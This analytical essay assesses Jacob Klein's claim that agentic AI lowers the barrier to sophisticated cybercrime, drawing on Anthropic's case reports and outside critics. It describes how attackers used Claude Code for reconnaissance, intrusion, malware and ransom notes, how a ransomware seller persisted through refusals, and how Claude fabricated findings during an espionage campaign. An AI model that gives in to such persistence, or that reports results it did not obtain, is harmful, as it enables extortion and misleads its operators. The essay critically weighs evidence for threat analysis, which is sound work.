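# Jacob Klein's argument that agentic AI lowers the barrier to sophisticated cybercrime

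## What Jacob Klein claims

Jacob Klein is head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and previously worked at Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to his RSA Conference speaker profile, *Jacob Klein*. His team looks for people who misuse Claude, investigates how they do it, and uses the findings to develop safeguards. Since August 2025, he and his colleagues have argued in reports, interviews and talks that AI lowers the barrier to sophisticated cybercrime.

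That argument contains at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The *skill claim* is that AI lets people with little technical ability do what used to require training. The *labour claim* is that AI lets one person, skilled or not, do the work of a team. The *every-stage claim* is that criminals now use AI throughout an operation, from choosing victims to collecting money. If a veteran intruder completes ten times as many break-ins with AI, that is evidence for the labour claim but not the skill claim. A beginner who spends three months getting a chatbot to produce one working piece of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for their release) is evidence for the skill claim, even though AI saved no labour.

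### From adviser to operator

All three claims depend on a change in what the software does. A chatbot returns text, so someone who asks it for a program that scans a network has to copy the program, run it, notice if it fails, and go back with the error message. Each step takes time and a little skill.

With an agentic coding tool, the user states a goal and the model writes a command to pursue it. The tool runs the command on a real machine and returns the output to the model, which writes the next command, until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool, works in the terminal, the text window from which programmers control a computer, and takes instructions in ordinary language. Programmers use it to build software, but someone who gets past the model's safeguards can use the same process to carry out an intrusion. In *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI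 threat*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Field (2025) quotes Klein as saying that AI systems are "not just a chatbot because they can now take multiple steps".

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), by Klein's team, describes Claude as both "technical consultant and active operator" in one criminal's campaign of data extortion, or stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The team uses the term *vibe hacking* for directing an agentic coding tool in ordinary language to carry out an intrusion. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and an AI writes it. Klein and a colleague, Alex, explained the case in a company video (transcript on Hugging Face). They said the criminal wrote a guide for Claude at the start and nudged it occasionally, while Claude did the hands-on work and moved from one victim to the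 next.

How much this matters depends on *uplift*, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. The team tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth in its most recent report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Uplift is easy to confuse with the amount of work the AI did. An agent could type every command in an attack and still provide very little uplift if the operator already had a script that would have worked just as well.

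### The statements in order

The team states the skill claim most plainly in the summary of Anthropic's August 2025 report, writing that actors with "few technical skills" have used AI for complex operations, such as developing ransomware, that would once have taken "years of training". It also makes the every-stage claim there, writing that cybercriminals are "embedding AI throughout their operations". The labour claim comes later, in the discussion of the extortion case, where the team concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of an entire criminal team.

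Klein's best-known statement dates from the same week. He told Field that "if you're a sophisticated actor", you can now use agents to do alone what would have required "maybe a team of sophisticated actors". He was talking about the extortion case, which he called the most sophisticated use of agents for cyber offence that he had seen. His statement makes the labour claim only for sophisticated actors, which excludes the people the report's summary is about.

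Klein also makes the claim about skill. Later in the same interview, he described North Korean workers who had obtained jobs at American companies under false identities as "people who don't know how to write code" and who know little English, and said they ask Claude to do everything. His two claims to The Verge are consistent because they concern different kinds of people.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the August report, uses evidence for one claim to support the other. It describes the offender in the extortion case as a "sophisticated cybercriminal", then predicts that such attacks will become more common because AI-assisted coding reduces the expertise that cybercrime requires. The prediction may well be right, but a skilled person getting a lot done is poor evidence for it. The announcement also broadens the claim about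 "all stages", which the report's summary applies to fraud, to cover both cybercriminals and fraudsters.

Press reports differed on the number of offenders. Field wrote of a "cybercrime ring", whereas Gizmodo reported Klein as saying that the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States. The difference hardly matters for the skill claim, but it matters a great deal for the labour claim, which depends on fewer people doing the work than it would normally take.

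Klein gave more interviews in November 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that in March attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to try to build malware or phishing lures. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to produce scripts and code faster. He called the September espionage campaign "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". He said that the human operator can now "scale themselves fairly dramatically", and estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten, but added that the operation still needed a human. These remarks are about how much labour AI saves a skilled group, rather than what it lets novices do.

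In April 2026 Klein gave a keynote at a summit in Arlington, Virginia, run by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. SANS Institute's *A Visual Summary of SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit 2026* (2026) gives the title as "This Is Not a Forecast: AI-Enabled Cyber, 12 Months On". The abstract on the SANS Institute website draws on nearly 600 banned actors. It describes "low-skilled operators clearing technical bars they couldn't before", which is the skill claim, and small teams performing at the level of an APT (an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a well-resourced and usually state-backed hacking group), which is the labour claim.

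On stage he went further, saying that AI was turning into "a core piece of architecture for bad actors", as SiliconANGLE reported in *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats, agentic attacks* (2026). This is closest to the every-stage claim, but it is about how much criminals depend on AI. They used to consult a model on the side and are now building their operations around one. He doesn't say here who the criminals are or how skilled they were beforehand.

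Klein also retold the 2025 history in the talk through three cases. According to SiliconANGLE, the first was a lone actor who built a fairly unsophisticated ransomware attack with Claude in the spring. The second was a Russian cybercriminal's extortion operation two months later, and the third was the Chinese group's operation in September, in which the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the actions by itself. "The human here has become the supervisor", he said of the last case. The cases fit the earlier history, but they complicate the skill claim because the users' resources grew along with the AI's share of the work. The most capable actor ran the most autonomous operation, so we can't tell from this sequence how much was due to better tools and how much to better operators.

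His team's September 2026 report has the boldest wording so far. Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic writes that AI has collapsed the "labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. That sentence is about labour rather than the skill mentioned in the heading, but the team later combines the two, writing that a year earlier the campaigns would have needed "many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". Anthropic's June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, which Klein co-authored, complicates this by using "orchestration", roughly the ability to make AI carry out a chain of tasks, rather than technical skill to separate low-risk from high-risk actors.

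### What evidence each claim would need

To support the claim about skill, one has to show that particular people could not have carried out their attacks without AI. The cleanest test would be to give the same task to two groups of beginners, one with AI and one with only ordinary tools and search engines, and compare the results. Investigators at an AI company have weaker evidence because they see only what a user typed. Sometimes this strongly suggests a lack of skill, as when someone employed as a programmer can't follow simple code. But experts in a hurry also ask basic questions, and a request for help doesn't prove that the person would have failed without it.

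The labour claim depends on how many people worked on the operation, how long they worked, how many victims they reached, and what a comparable operation took before agents existed. The offender's ability is irrelevant to it. The labour counted has to include work done in advance, such as building the *framework*, the software that attackers put around a model to give it tools and chain its tasks together. Klein's figure of about ten people is an informed estimate by someone who had seen the activity, not a measurement, and another analyst might have said four or fifteen.

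The every-stage claim can mean that some operations have used AI from beginning to end, or that criminals in general now work this way. A detailed log of a single case is enough to show the first, and Klein described the extortion case to Field in these terms, with Claude "executing the operation end-to-end". The announcement's wording suggests the second, which is much harder to show, since it would take a sample of cybercrime that includes operations in which nobody used AI. Anthropic can't draw such a sample from its own accounts, because criminals who never used Claude aren't in them. The presence of AI at a stage also doesn't establish uplift at that stage. A thief who has Claude translate a ransom note is using AI to collect money, but might have managed with a dictionary.

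### The argument at its strongest

Klein has not set out a formal argument, but his statements combine into one that is stronger than any of them alone. Serious cybercrime used to be limited because few people had the skill for it and those who did had limited time. If *P* people are able and willing to carry out serious intrusions and each can manage *r* a year, the yearly total is *P* × *r*. Klein's skill claim is that AI raises *P*, and his labour claim is that it raises *r*, so if both are true the effects multiply. Doubling both would quadruple the total. Newcomers would probably be less capable than veterans, so the product somewhat overstates the increase, but the total would still rise.

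The two claims also support each other. Members of a criminal team contribute different skills. One knows how to get in, another how to find the valuable files on an unfamiliar network, and another how to write a convincing threat in the victim's language. An agent that replaces the team must supply all these skills, so even Klein's "sophisticated actor" gains skills he or she lacked. Partners also take a share of the money, and they can quarrel, leave or talk to the police.

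North Korea's job fraud is an example of the skill limit. The regime used to train its workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic inferred in its August report that the regime could send out only as many as it could train. If an agent can replace that training, the regime is no longer limited to the number of workers it can train.

None of this requires AI to invent new kinds of attack. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic sees the larger risk in ordinary operations that run faster and across more targets with fewer resources, and plays down the common worry about AI producing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) at scale. Small organisations would be most affected. Skilled attackers have little reason to spend a week on a church, but the extortionist's victims included one. In the video on Hugging Face, the investigators say that a church probably has no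 automated defence, and that an agent can find and remove the data before a human has time to review an alert.

Klein's claim that AI helps at every stage matters to his argument because, if AI helped only with writing malware, an operation would still stall at the next step its operator lacked the skill or time to do. The hardest remaining step limits how far the barrier falls. AI may be unable to help with some steps, such as getting victims to pay and collecting the money without being traced by the police. If those steps are the real bottlenecks, more skill and more hours will produce more break-ins without a proportional increase in crime.

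### Klein's own qualifications

Klein has been fairly careful about how common such misuse is. Near the start of the video, he says that "these cases are very rare" and not typical of how people use Claude. His team similarly cautions in its 2026 report that Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and that they "aren't typical misuse". Misuse could be rare among Claude's users even if AI use were common among criminals, because criminals are a tiny part of the user base. The selection of striking cases is a more serious limit on the evidence, because extreme cases don't show how much AI helps the average offender.

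He and his team also say the problem isn't limited to Claude. In the August report Anthropic writes that the cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", and in the video the investigators agree when the host makes the same point. The "likely" is warranted, because Anthropic sees only its own traffic directly and hears about the rest from partners. If the inference is right, Claude's records understate the problem, and an offender banned by Anthropic can carry on with another company's model.

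## The criminal cases published in August 2025

Klein's team first supported these claims with ten case studies in its August 2025 report. In its announcement, Anthropic summarised three of them: an extortion campaign, a ransomware seller and North Korea's job fraud. The report gives the other seven about a page each, but they contain most of the evidence for the claim that criminals use AI at every stage of their operations.

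### The extortion campaign

Anthropic labels each actor it tracks "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number. GTG-2002 is the extortionist Klein was talking about when he told The Verge that one person could now do a team's work. In about a month, this operator attacked at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and a church, and demanded sums from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted over three months, which is compatible with Anthropic's figure because Anthropic counted only the organisations affected in the last month.

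Anthropic divides the operation into five stages. In the first, reconnaissance, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN gateways, through which staff connect to an organisation's network from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. The human operator had decided what to look for. In the video transcript on Hugging Face, the investigators explain that the operator wanted organisations in any sector with a certain type of VPN, whose passwords the operator might already have or be able to guess.

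The next stage was breaking into the networks and collecting more passwords. Claude Code picked out the most important machines on each network, extracted credentials and helped with lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others inside the same network). It isn't quite clear whether a human or Claude carried out the intrusions. Anthropic's report describes Claude's role at this stage as support and "guidance" during live intrusions, which suggests that a human was acting on its advice. In the video, the investigators describe the human as only nudging Claude, which suggests that Claude was carrying out the intrusions itself.

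In the third stage, Claude wrote malware and offered alternatives when the first attempts to evade security software failed. In the fourth, it extracted and organised the data, which included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents subject to American arms-export controls.

In the last stage, the operator asked Claude to analyse the stolen files and work out how to make money from them. Claude drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the data, and blackmailing individuals who appeared in it. It also wrote ransom notes that included the victim's financial figures and number of employees and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. With the church, the threat was to reveal who the donors were and how much they gave. Claude probably saved the most labour at this stage, because someone would otherwise have had to read every victim's files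 closely enough to know which disclosures would harm that victim.

The guide that the operator wrote for Claude gives some idea of what they could do unaided. The simulated version that Anthropic published covers finding user accounts and harvesting credentials, and includes a seven-step checklist for each new network. The operator had probably broken into networks before, which fits the announcement's description of a "sophisticated cybercriminal". However, a person could piece together a similar document from training material for security testers, and Anthropic stresses that the guide only set out preferences, leaving Claude to decide how to get into a network and what to take. Still, the operator had preferred methods, which makes them a poor example of someone with no skills.

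The case therefore supports the labour claim much better than the skill claim. What appears to have been one person attacked seventeen organisations in a month, more than one every two days. It is harder to say how much labour Claude saved, because Anthropic offers no comparable operation from before agents existed. In the report, Anthropic says that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for an individual working manually. In the announcement, it makes the considerably stronger claim that the attack would otherwise have needed a team.

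Anthropic wrote in November 2025, in its account of the Chinese espionage campaign, that in the summer's vibe hacking "humans were very much still in the loop", directing the operations. That is hard to reconcile with Klein's remark that Claude was executing the operation end to end, unless he meant only that Claude had a part in every stage. It's unclear how many victims paid, or how much, so the case shows that one person with an agent can make a lot of demands in a month, but not that the extra demands brought in extra money.

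### The ransomware seller

The case that best supports the skill claim is GTG-5004, a seller based in Britain who had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller offered ransomware-as-a-service, in which a developer supplies the software and customers carry out the attacks. The ransomware alone cost $400. A full kit, with a console for managing victims, cost $800, and a separate tool for hiding malicious programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

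Anthropic judged that, without Claude, the seller could not write or fix the encryption or the parts that manipulate the inner workings of Windows. In addition to the seller's requests, the investigators had forum advertisements, which they traced back to activity on the Claude account, and a technical analysis, in which they found the ransomware "capable". Of all the cases, this one comes closest to what the skill claim requires, because there was a finished product and its maker apparently could not have built it alone.

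According to the investigators in the video, Claude refused many of the seller's requests, but the seller persisted until Claude wrote the pieces of code they wanted. The software began with basic encryption, then gained features that stop victims recovering their files, and later the infrastructure for controlling infected machines. Anthropic attributes this progress to the seller's "continued directional prompting", which suggests that the seller knew roughly what good ransomware should do, though Claude may have suggested some of the features too. A person can understand a product and its market well without being able to program. If that describes this seller, Claude supplied the programming skill but not the rest of what a ransomware developer needs to know.

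It is also unclear whether the case involved agents. Anthropic's account refers to Claude throughout and never to Claude Code, and the first sales post dates from 17 January 2025. The seller may have copied code out of a chat window. If so, the case is good evidence that AI models can replace programming skill, but rather weak evidence that agentic coding tools lowered the barrier.

The bigger gap is in the evidence about customers. Anthropic documents the prices, the forum posts and some demonstration videos, but doesn't identify a buyer, a particular sale or a victim. It announced that the packages "were sold" to other cybercriminals, but the evidence in its report is of marketing. An advertisement on a criminal forum is weak evidence that a package was sold, and even weaker evidence that it was used in an attack.

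Even if people did buy the software, they didn't need AI to get ransomware, because ransomware-as-a-service already let customers buy it instead of writing their own. In this case, Claude lowered the barrier to becoming a supplier. Another supplier makes much difference only if its product is cheaper or better than what criminals could already buy, or if ransomware was in short supply, which it probably wasn't.

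### North Korea's remote workers

The North Korean case also supports the skill claim, on a larger scale, though the crime is very different. The workers used Claude to invent professional histories, prepare for interviews, pass coding tests and then do the job. Anthropic found them by following up public reporting on the scheme with information from private partners. It could hardly have found them from their conversations alone, since the investigators say only about 10 percent of the activity looked suspicious, mainly false CVs and answers to interview questions.

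The rest looked like office work. Building the visible parts of websites made up 61 percent of the use, other programming and scripting 26 percent, and work on servers 3 percent. Anthropic estimates that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with active employment.

It inferred the workers' dependence on Claude largely from their elementary questions. The report's simulated examples include asking what a database address in some code means, how to use Outlook, and what a smiley emoticon means. In the video, the investigators mention someone who asked what a muffin was, and then how it differed from a cupcake.

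The inference is fairly convincing for the person who asked about the database address, but less so for the group. People ask about what they don't know, and whatever a worker can do alone never reaches Claude, so the questions make everyone look less able than they are. The investigators also say that one invented employee might be "one individual or many individuals". If it was many, a beginner's questions and a competent colleague's code could come from the same persona. Some of the behaviour is also common among people who can program well. The video's host, an Anthropic employee, said "I mean, I do that too now" when the investigators described workers pasting a whole list of tasks into Claude and asking how to start.

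The investigators say this fraud began before language models and took off during the COVID pandemic, so AI did not create it. The FBI's estimate that it brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year covers the whole scheme, not just what AI added. Anthropic thinks each worker can now "likely" hold several jobs at once, which would also support the labour claim, but it doesn't report how many jobs each worker held before and after AI.

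Geoff White, an outside specialist who co-presents a podcast about North Korean hackers, found the mechanism plausible. He said in the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* (2025) that these workers are often cut off from the outside world "culturally and technically", and that agentic AI can help them overcome those barriers and get a job.

Holding a job by deception is still very different from conducting an intrusion. An employer gives the worker an account, explains the task, answers questions and wants the work to succeed. The work is mostly lawful programming, which Anthropic designed Claude to help with, and code reviewers correct mistakes. An intruder has to find a way through an unfamiliar network whose owners are trying to keep people out, and one mistake can end the operation. Someone who can build a settings page with Claude's help may be unable to break into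 a network, even with the same help.

The two crimes can overlap, because a fraudulent employee has access to the company's systems and could steal from them. But the employee gets that access by being hired, which takes little hacking skill. The case is good evidence that AI lets less skilled people commit a profitable fraud, and only indirect evidence about sophisticated cybercrime.

### AI at every stage

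The every-stage claim draws on a wider set of cases, including a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic mapped the attackers' requests onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they do it), and found that they had used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics. Anthropic writes in the report that the actor "appears to have compromised" major Vietnamese providers, but mentions only an attempt in the announcement.

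This case is problematic as evidence about criminals because the actor had the characteristics of a Chinese state hacking group and was probably collecting intelligence. The actor also showed expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. Claude advised and wrote code for people who already knew the field.

The count of 12 tactics also measures only breadth. One request for help with a tactic is enough to include it, even if the answer was useless. Guru, Moix and Klein later found that breadth is a poor guide to danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match, between the range of techniques for which an actor used AI and the actor's risk score.

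The other evidence comes from four fraud services. One person, active on a Russian-language forum, used Claude to sort data stolen from infected computers and profile the victims from their browsing habits. A Spanish speaker used Claude Code to maintain and improve an invitation-only site that checks and resells stolen credit cards. Anthropic says the site's features would typically need a team of skilled developers, which gives the labour claim a little support.

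The third service was a Telegram bot that helped people run romance scams, in which the scammer pretends to fall in love with the victim to get money. It had over 10,000 users a month and combined several AI models, with Claude writing the emotionally intelligent replies. A user could upload a photograph of the victim and ask for a suitable compliment. Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher. Of the four services, it best supports the skill claim, because it gave users fluent messages in languages they spoke badly. But the number of users doesn't show how many victims they deceived, or how well they would have managed with an ordinary translation program.

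The fourth was a service selling synthetic identities, meaning invented people with plausible personal details. The report's description of what the actor did repeats the text about the credit-card site word for word, which looks like an editing mistake. As a result, the report offers little evidence for its claim about AI-made false identities except the North Korean CVs.

These cases show criminals using AI to choose victims, build tools, deceive people and handle stolen goods. Anthropic calls the result an "end-to-end" supply chain, but it assembled that chain from separate actors, each of whom used AI for one part of the business. Only GTG-2002 used AI throughout, from the choice of targets to the ransom note. One good example among the criminal cases is too little to show that criminals in general work this way.

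Anthropic's report also describes a "No-code malware development campaign", in which a Russian-speaking developer had Claude write malware disguised as ordinary applications. The developer had strong knowledge of how Windows works internally and relied on Claude for the implementation. They could probably have written some of the code themselves, though they may have written none, so the case supports the claim that AI saves labour. The label "no-code", which Anthropic also uses for the British ransomware seller, therefore doesn't reliably indicate a beginner.

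This case has better outside evidence than the British case. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code, and people in Russia, Britain and Ukraine submitted them. Anthropic thinks this may mean the malware was in active use. Some of the submissions may have come from victims or their security software, but the developer could also have been testing whether antivirus programs would detect the malware.

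### Limits common to the cases

Klein's team chose all ten cases, and nearly everything publicly known about them comes from Anthropic. *Incident 1201* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists three reports of the events: Anthropic's announcement and two news articles that draw on the company's account. Even a company with no commercial motive would probably have published its most striking cases, though some critics regard such reports as marketing.

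Anthropic's investigators found the extortionist and the Vietnam campaign through ad hoc threat hunting. They found the Russian-speaking developer with Clio, an automated tool that analyses how people use Claude while protecting their privacy, and learned of other cases from outside tips. Cases found in these ways can establish that such crimes happen but not how often, since the investigators may have missed other extortionists.

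Inferring skill from prompts can also make a novice look like an expert if the model supplies the expertise. Anthropic credits the operator of the credit-card site with "sophisticated technical capabilities", but the evidence is a system the operator built with Claude Code, so it's hard to know how much of the skill was the operator's. Outside readers can't settle such questions, because the prompts in the report are simulations that Anthropic's team wrote to illustrate the real ones.

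The difficulty remains with more data. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and had Claude grade each actor's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. These grades are presumably more consistent than individual investigators' impressions, but they are still based on what people did with AI. The team also included only accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail, which may leave out people who asked for little because they needed little help.

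The August 2025 report's biggest omission is a comparison with what the same people would have done without AI. It doesn't estimate uplift for any of its cases. Anthropic tries to make that comparison in its September 2026 report. When the August report came out, White told the BBC in response that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves" and that many ransomware intrusions still relied on familiar tricks such as phishing emails.

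The report's closest thing to a comparison, though an unintended one, is the case of a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job interviews. The group opened four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. It then developed new malware and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims. Losing those accounts clearly didn't stop the group, but this isn't a clean test because it may have used another company's model or other Claude accounts that Anthropic missed.

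## The objections that experts still do the hard part and that novices gain little

Klein's team gave its full account of the Chinese espionage campaign in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), and labelled the group behind it GTG-1002. Critics replied that skilled people had done the difficult part, and that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much the AI had added. Researchers who study criminal forums object instead that beginners get little out of AI.

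### The espionage campaign

GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". VentureBeat, a technology news site, puts the number at four, about 13 percent of the targets. CyberScoop wrongly reported at the start of its article that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which is roughly the number it targeted.

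A human operator began each attack by entering a target. The group's framework then split the work into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, and a human decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened, searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A human approved what to take. Claude kept notes throughout. Anthropic thinks the group later handed its access to other teams.

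In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic estimates that AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, with humans making perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) exaggerated this into "a fully automated cyberattack", though Klein had told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Rob Bair, who works on national security at Anthropic, also exaggerates in The CyberWire's *AI Security Brief 7.2.26* (2026), where he calls the same operation "fully autonomous".

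### The button and the framework

According to VentureBeat, Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers conducted their attacks "literally with the click of a button". He also mentioned the click to CyberScoop, but said that people had to build the framework first, which he called "the hardest part of this entire system".

The two statements are compatible, since one is about using the framework and the other about building it. If an expert built the framework and then gave it to a beginner, the skill claim might be true of the beginner. Criminals who rent ransomware already benefit from other people's skill in this way.

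Klein went further when he told VentureBeat that what once required specialised skills "now requires basic prompting knowledge". That could be true only of people who already have such a framework, and GTG-1002 is not an example of a beginner using one. Anthropic says more cautiously in its announcement that less experienced groups can now "potentially" carry out attacks like this.

It expects the methods to spread because the group relied mostly on open-source tools made for security testing, and the custom work was connecting those tools to Claude. A competent programmer could do much of the connecting without being an expert intruder, so copying is plausible. But Klein's own remark about the hardest part is a reason to doubt that many beginners could manage it.

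The operators also had to check Claude's work. Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Testing a password takes little skill, but it takes more experience to recognise that a supposed secret is public, or to judge whether a break-in is worth the risk of detection. A beginner could approve everything, but we don't know how much worse the operation would then go.

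Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, suggests that these errors may explain why so few attacks succeeded. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), he also notes that getting AI systems to work reliably is a general problem. He may be right about the cause, but a success rate of four in 30 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same targets a human team would have breached.

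### How much more one person could do

Suppose an intrusion takes *H* hours of human work and AI takes over a share *a* of it. The human is left with (1 − *a*) × *H* hours. In the time that one intrusion used to take, the same person can therefore carry out

1 / (1 − *a*)

intrusions. At 80 percent this is 5, and at 90 percent it is 10. The upper figure matches Klein's estimate that the work would have taken about ten people. The match is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same team made both estimates from the same activity. VentureBeat also credits Anthropic's report with a figure of "10-15 skilled operators", but that figure isn't in the report.

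The result depends heavily on the estimate of AI's share of the work. Raising that share from 80 to 90 percent halves the human's work and so doubles the person's capacity. If AI did only half the work, a person's capacity would be just twice what it is without AI. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubts the 90 percent figure because people still had to correct errors and supervise the critical decisions.

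The calculation also treats a share of tasks as the same share of hours. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, which don't directly measure how many human hours Claude replaced. If an intrusion has 100 tasks, of which 90 take a person ten minutes each and the other 10 take ninety minutes each, both groups take 15 hours. An AI that does all the quick tasks completes 90 percent of the tasks but saves only half the hours, so the person's capacity doubles instead of growing tenfold.

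Anthropic gives two examples that suggest an even smaller human share. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes. If we pair the low figures together and the high figures together, the human did about 3 to 5 percent of the work by time, which would multiply capacity by roughly 19 to 31. But this calculation uses Claude's hours rather than the hours a person would have needed, and it leaves out failed attempts and the time spent building the framework.

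That preparation could change the result a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the framework took 500 hours to build, that an intrusion by hand takes 100 hours, and that AI does 90 percent of the work in each intrusion, leaving 10 hours for people. Attacking 30 targets would take 3,000 hours by hand and 800 with the framework, so capacity would grow a little less than fourfold. With only three targets, the attackers would spend 530 hours on work they could have done by hand in 300. The saving approaches tenfold only if the group attacks many more targets or gets the framework from someone else.

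This arithmetic doesn't measure how much skill the remaining work takes. If the last tenth needs an expert, AI lets each expert do ten times as much but doesn't help a beginner. If the last tenth consists of pressing "approve", a beginner can run the whole operation, even though *a* is the same. GTG-1002 is therefore fairly good evidence that AI saves labour for a skilled, well-resourced group, but very weak evidence that it replaces skill.

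### What outsiders could not check

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but identified the main gap in its evidence. She wrote that we still don't know which tasks AI really accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling", CyberScoop reported. She also wanted to know where the model had failed and how often people had to intervene.

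Mitrokotsa thinks existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies, in which case the gain from AI might be small. Professional hackers already automate some of their work, and state groups have done so for years. If ordinary scripts would already have done a share *s* of the work, the same arithmetic puts the gain from adding AI at (1 − *s*) / (1 − *a*). With scripts doing half, the gain falls from 5–10 to 2.5–5. That would still be large, but Anthropic hasn't published enough for anyone to estimate *s*.

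Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. He added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". That is a good reason for defenders not to panic, but it barely weakens Klein's argument, which is about cheaper and faster use of known methods. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and New York University, took this view in Live Science, where he called the attacks themselves trivial but said he was worried by how far the AI had coordinated them.

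Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, accepted that Claude gave the attackers speed and scale, but asked whether that was enough to make hackers prefer an error-prone language model to other kinds of automation. She also found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely watched American model when they could have built their own tool, and suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen. If so, the campaign was partly a demonstration and would be a poor guide to what criminals find worthwhile. But this is speculation about motive, and the group may simply have found Claude better than the alternatives and expected to avoid detection for long enough.

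Others suspected Anthropic's motives. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accuses the company of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models of its own, so LeCun was not neutral either. In Semafor's *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, Jones (2025) makes the milder charge that such disclosures advertise how powerful Claude is and strengthen Anthropic's reputation for openness.

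Anthropic benefits from the disclosure, which is a reason to want outside confirmation but not evidence that the account is false. It also published details that make the campaign less impressive, including Claude's fabricated results and the small number of successes. Its announcement did contain one embarrassing mistake, originally giving the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

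Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. "Within private circles, we are sharing", he said. This answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but as Murray points out, organisations outside those circles can't check whether the same group attacked them. The security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in its own report on a suspected Chinese group that used AI, so public disclosure is at least sometimes possible.

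Sharing indicators also wouldn't settle Easterly's question, because an address or a file signature can help confirm that an intrusion happened but doesn't show whether a person, a script or Claude chose the next step. To determine that, outsiders would need activity logs, including records of failed attempts, and preferably a comparison with a similar operation run without AI.

### What people say on criminal forums

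The argument over GTG-1002 is about how much AI helped experts. Finding out whether beginners gain requires looking at ordinary offenders. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied them in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for AI-related words to gather 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely.

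The researchers drew 600 of these threads from random samples, half of them spread across topics. A language model picked out the other 2,603 as related to vibe coding or vibe hacking. The researchers warn that these threads give a misleading picture of usual activity on the forums. The selection is still useful for testing the skill claim, because anyone boasting that AI had turned them into a hacker would probably appear there.

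The researchers trace the lack of such success stories to changes that began well before AI. In the 1980s, hackers mostly built their own tools. By the 1990s, beginners known as "skids" were using other people's tools without understanding them. Sellers later began to offer whole attacks as a service, so a newcomer can already buy or download a working attack or tool. Coding is now a fairly marginal skill in this economy, and criminal businesses are more likely to struggle with administration, customers and getting the money out.

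If this is right, AI could reduce the programming skill that offenders need, as Klein claims, and still have little effect on crime, because most of them already knew how to get around that barrier. The objection is strongest for the low-cost, high-volume crimes that are most common on these forums. It is weaker for intrusions into particular organisations, where a ready-made program may not fit the network and the attacker has to adapt.

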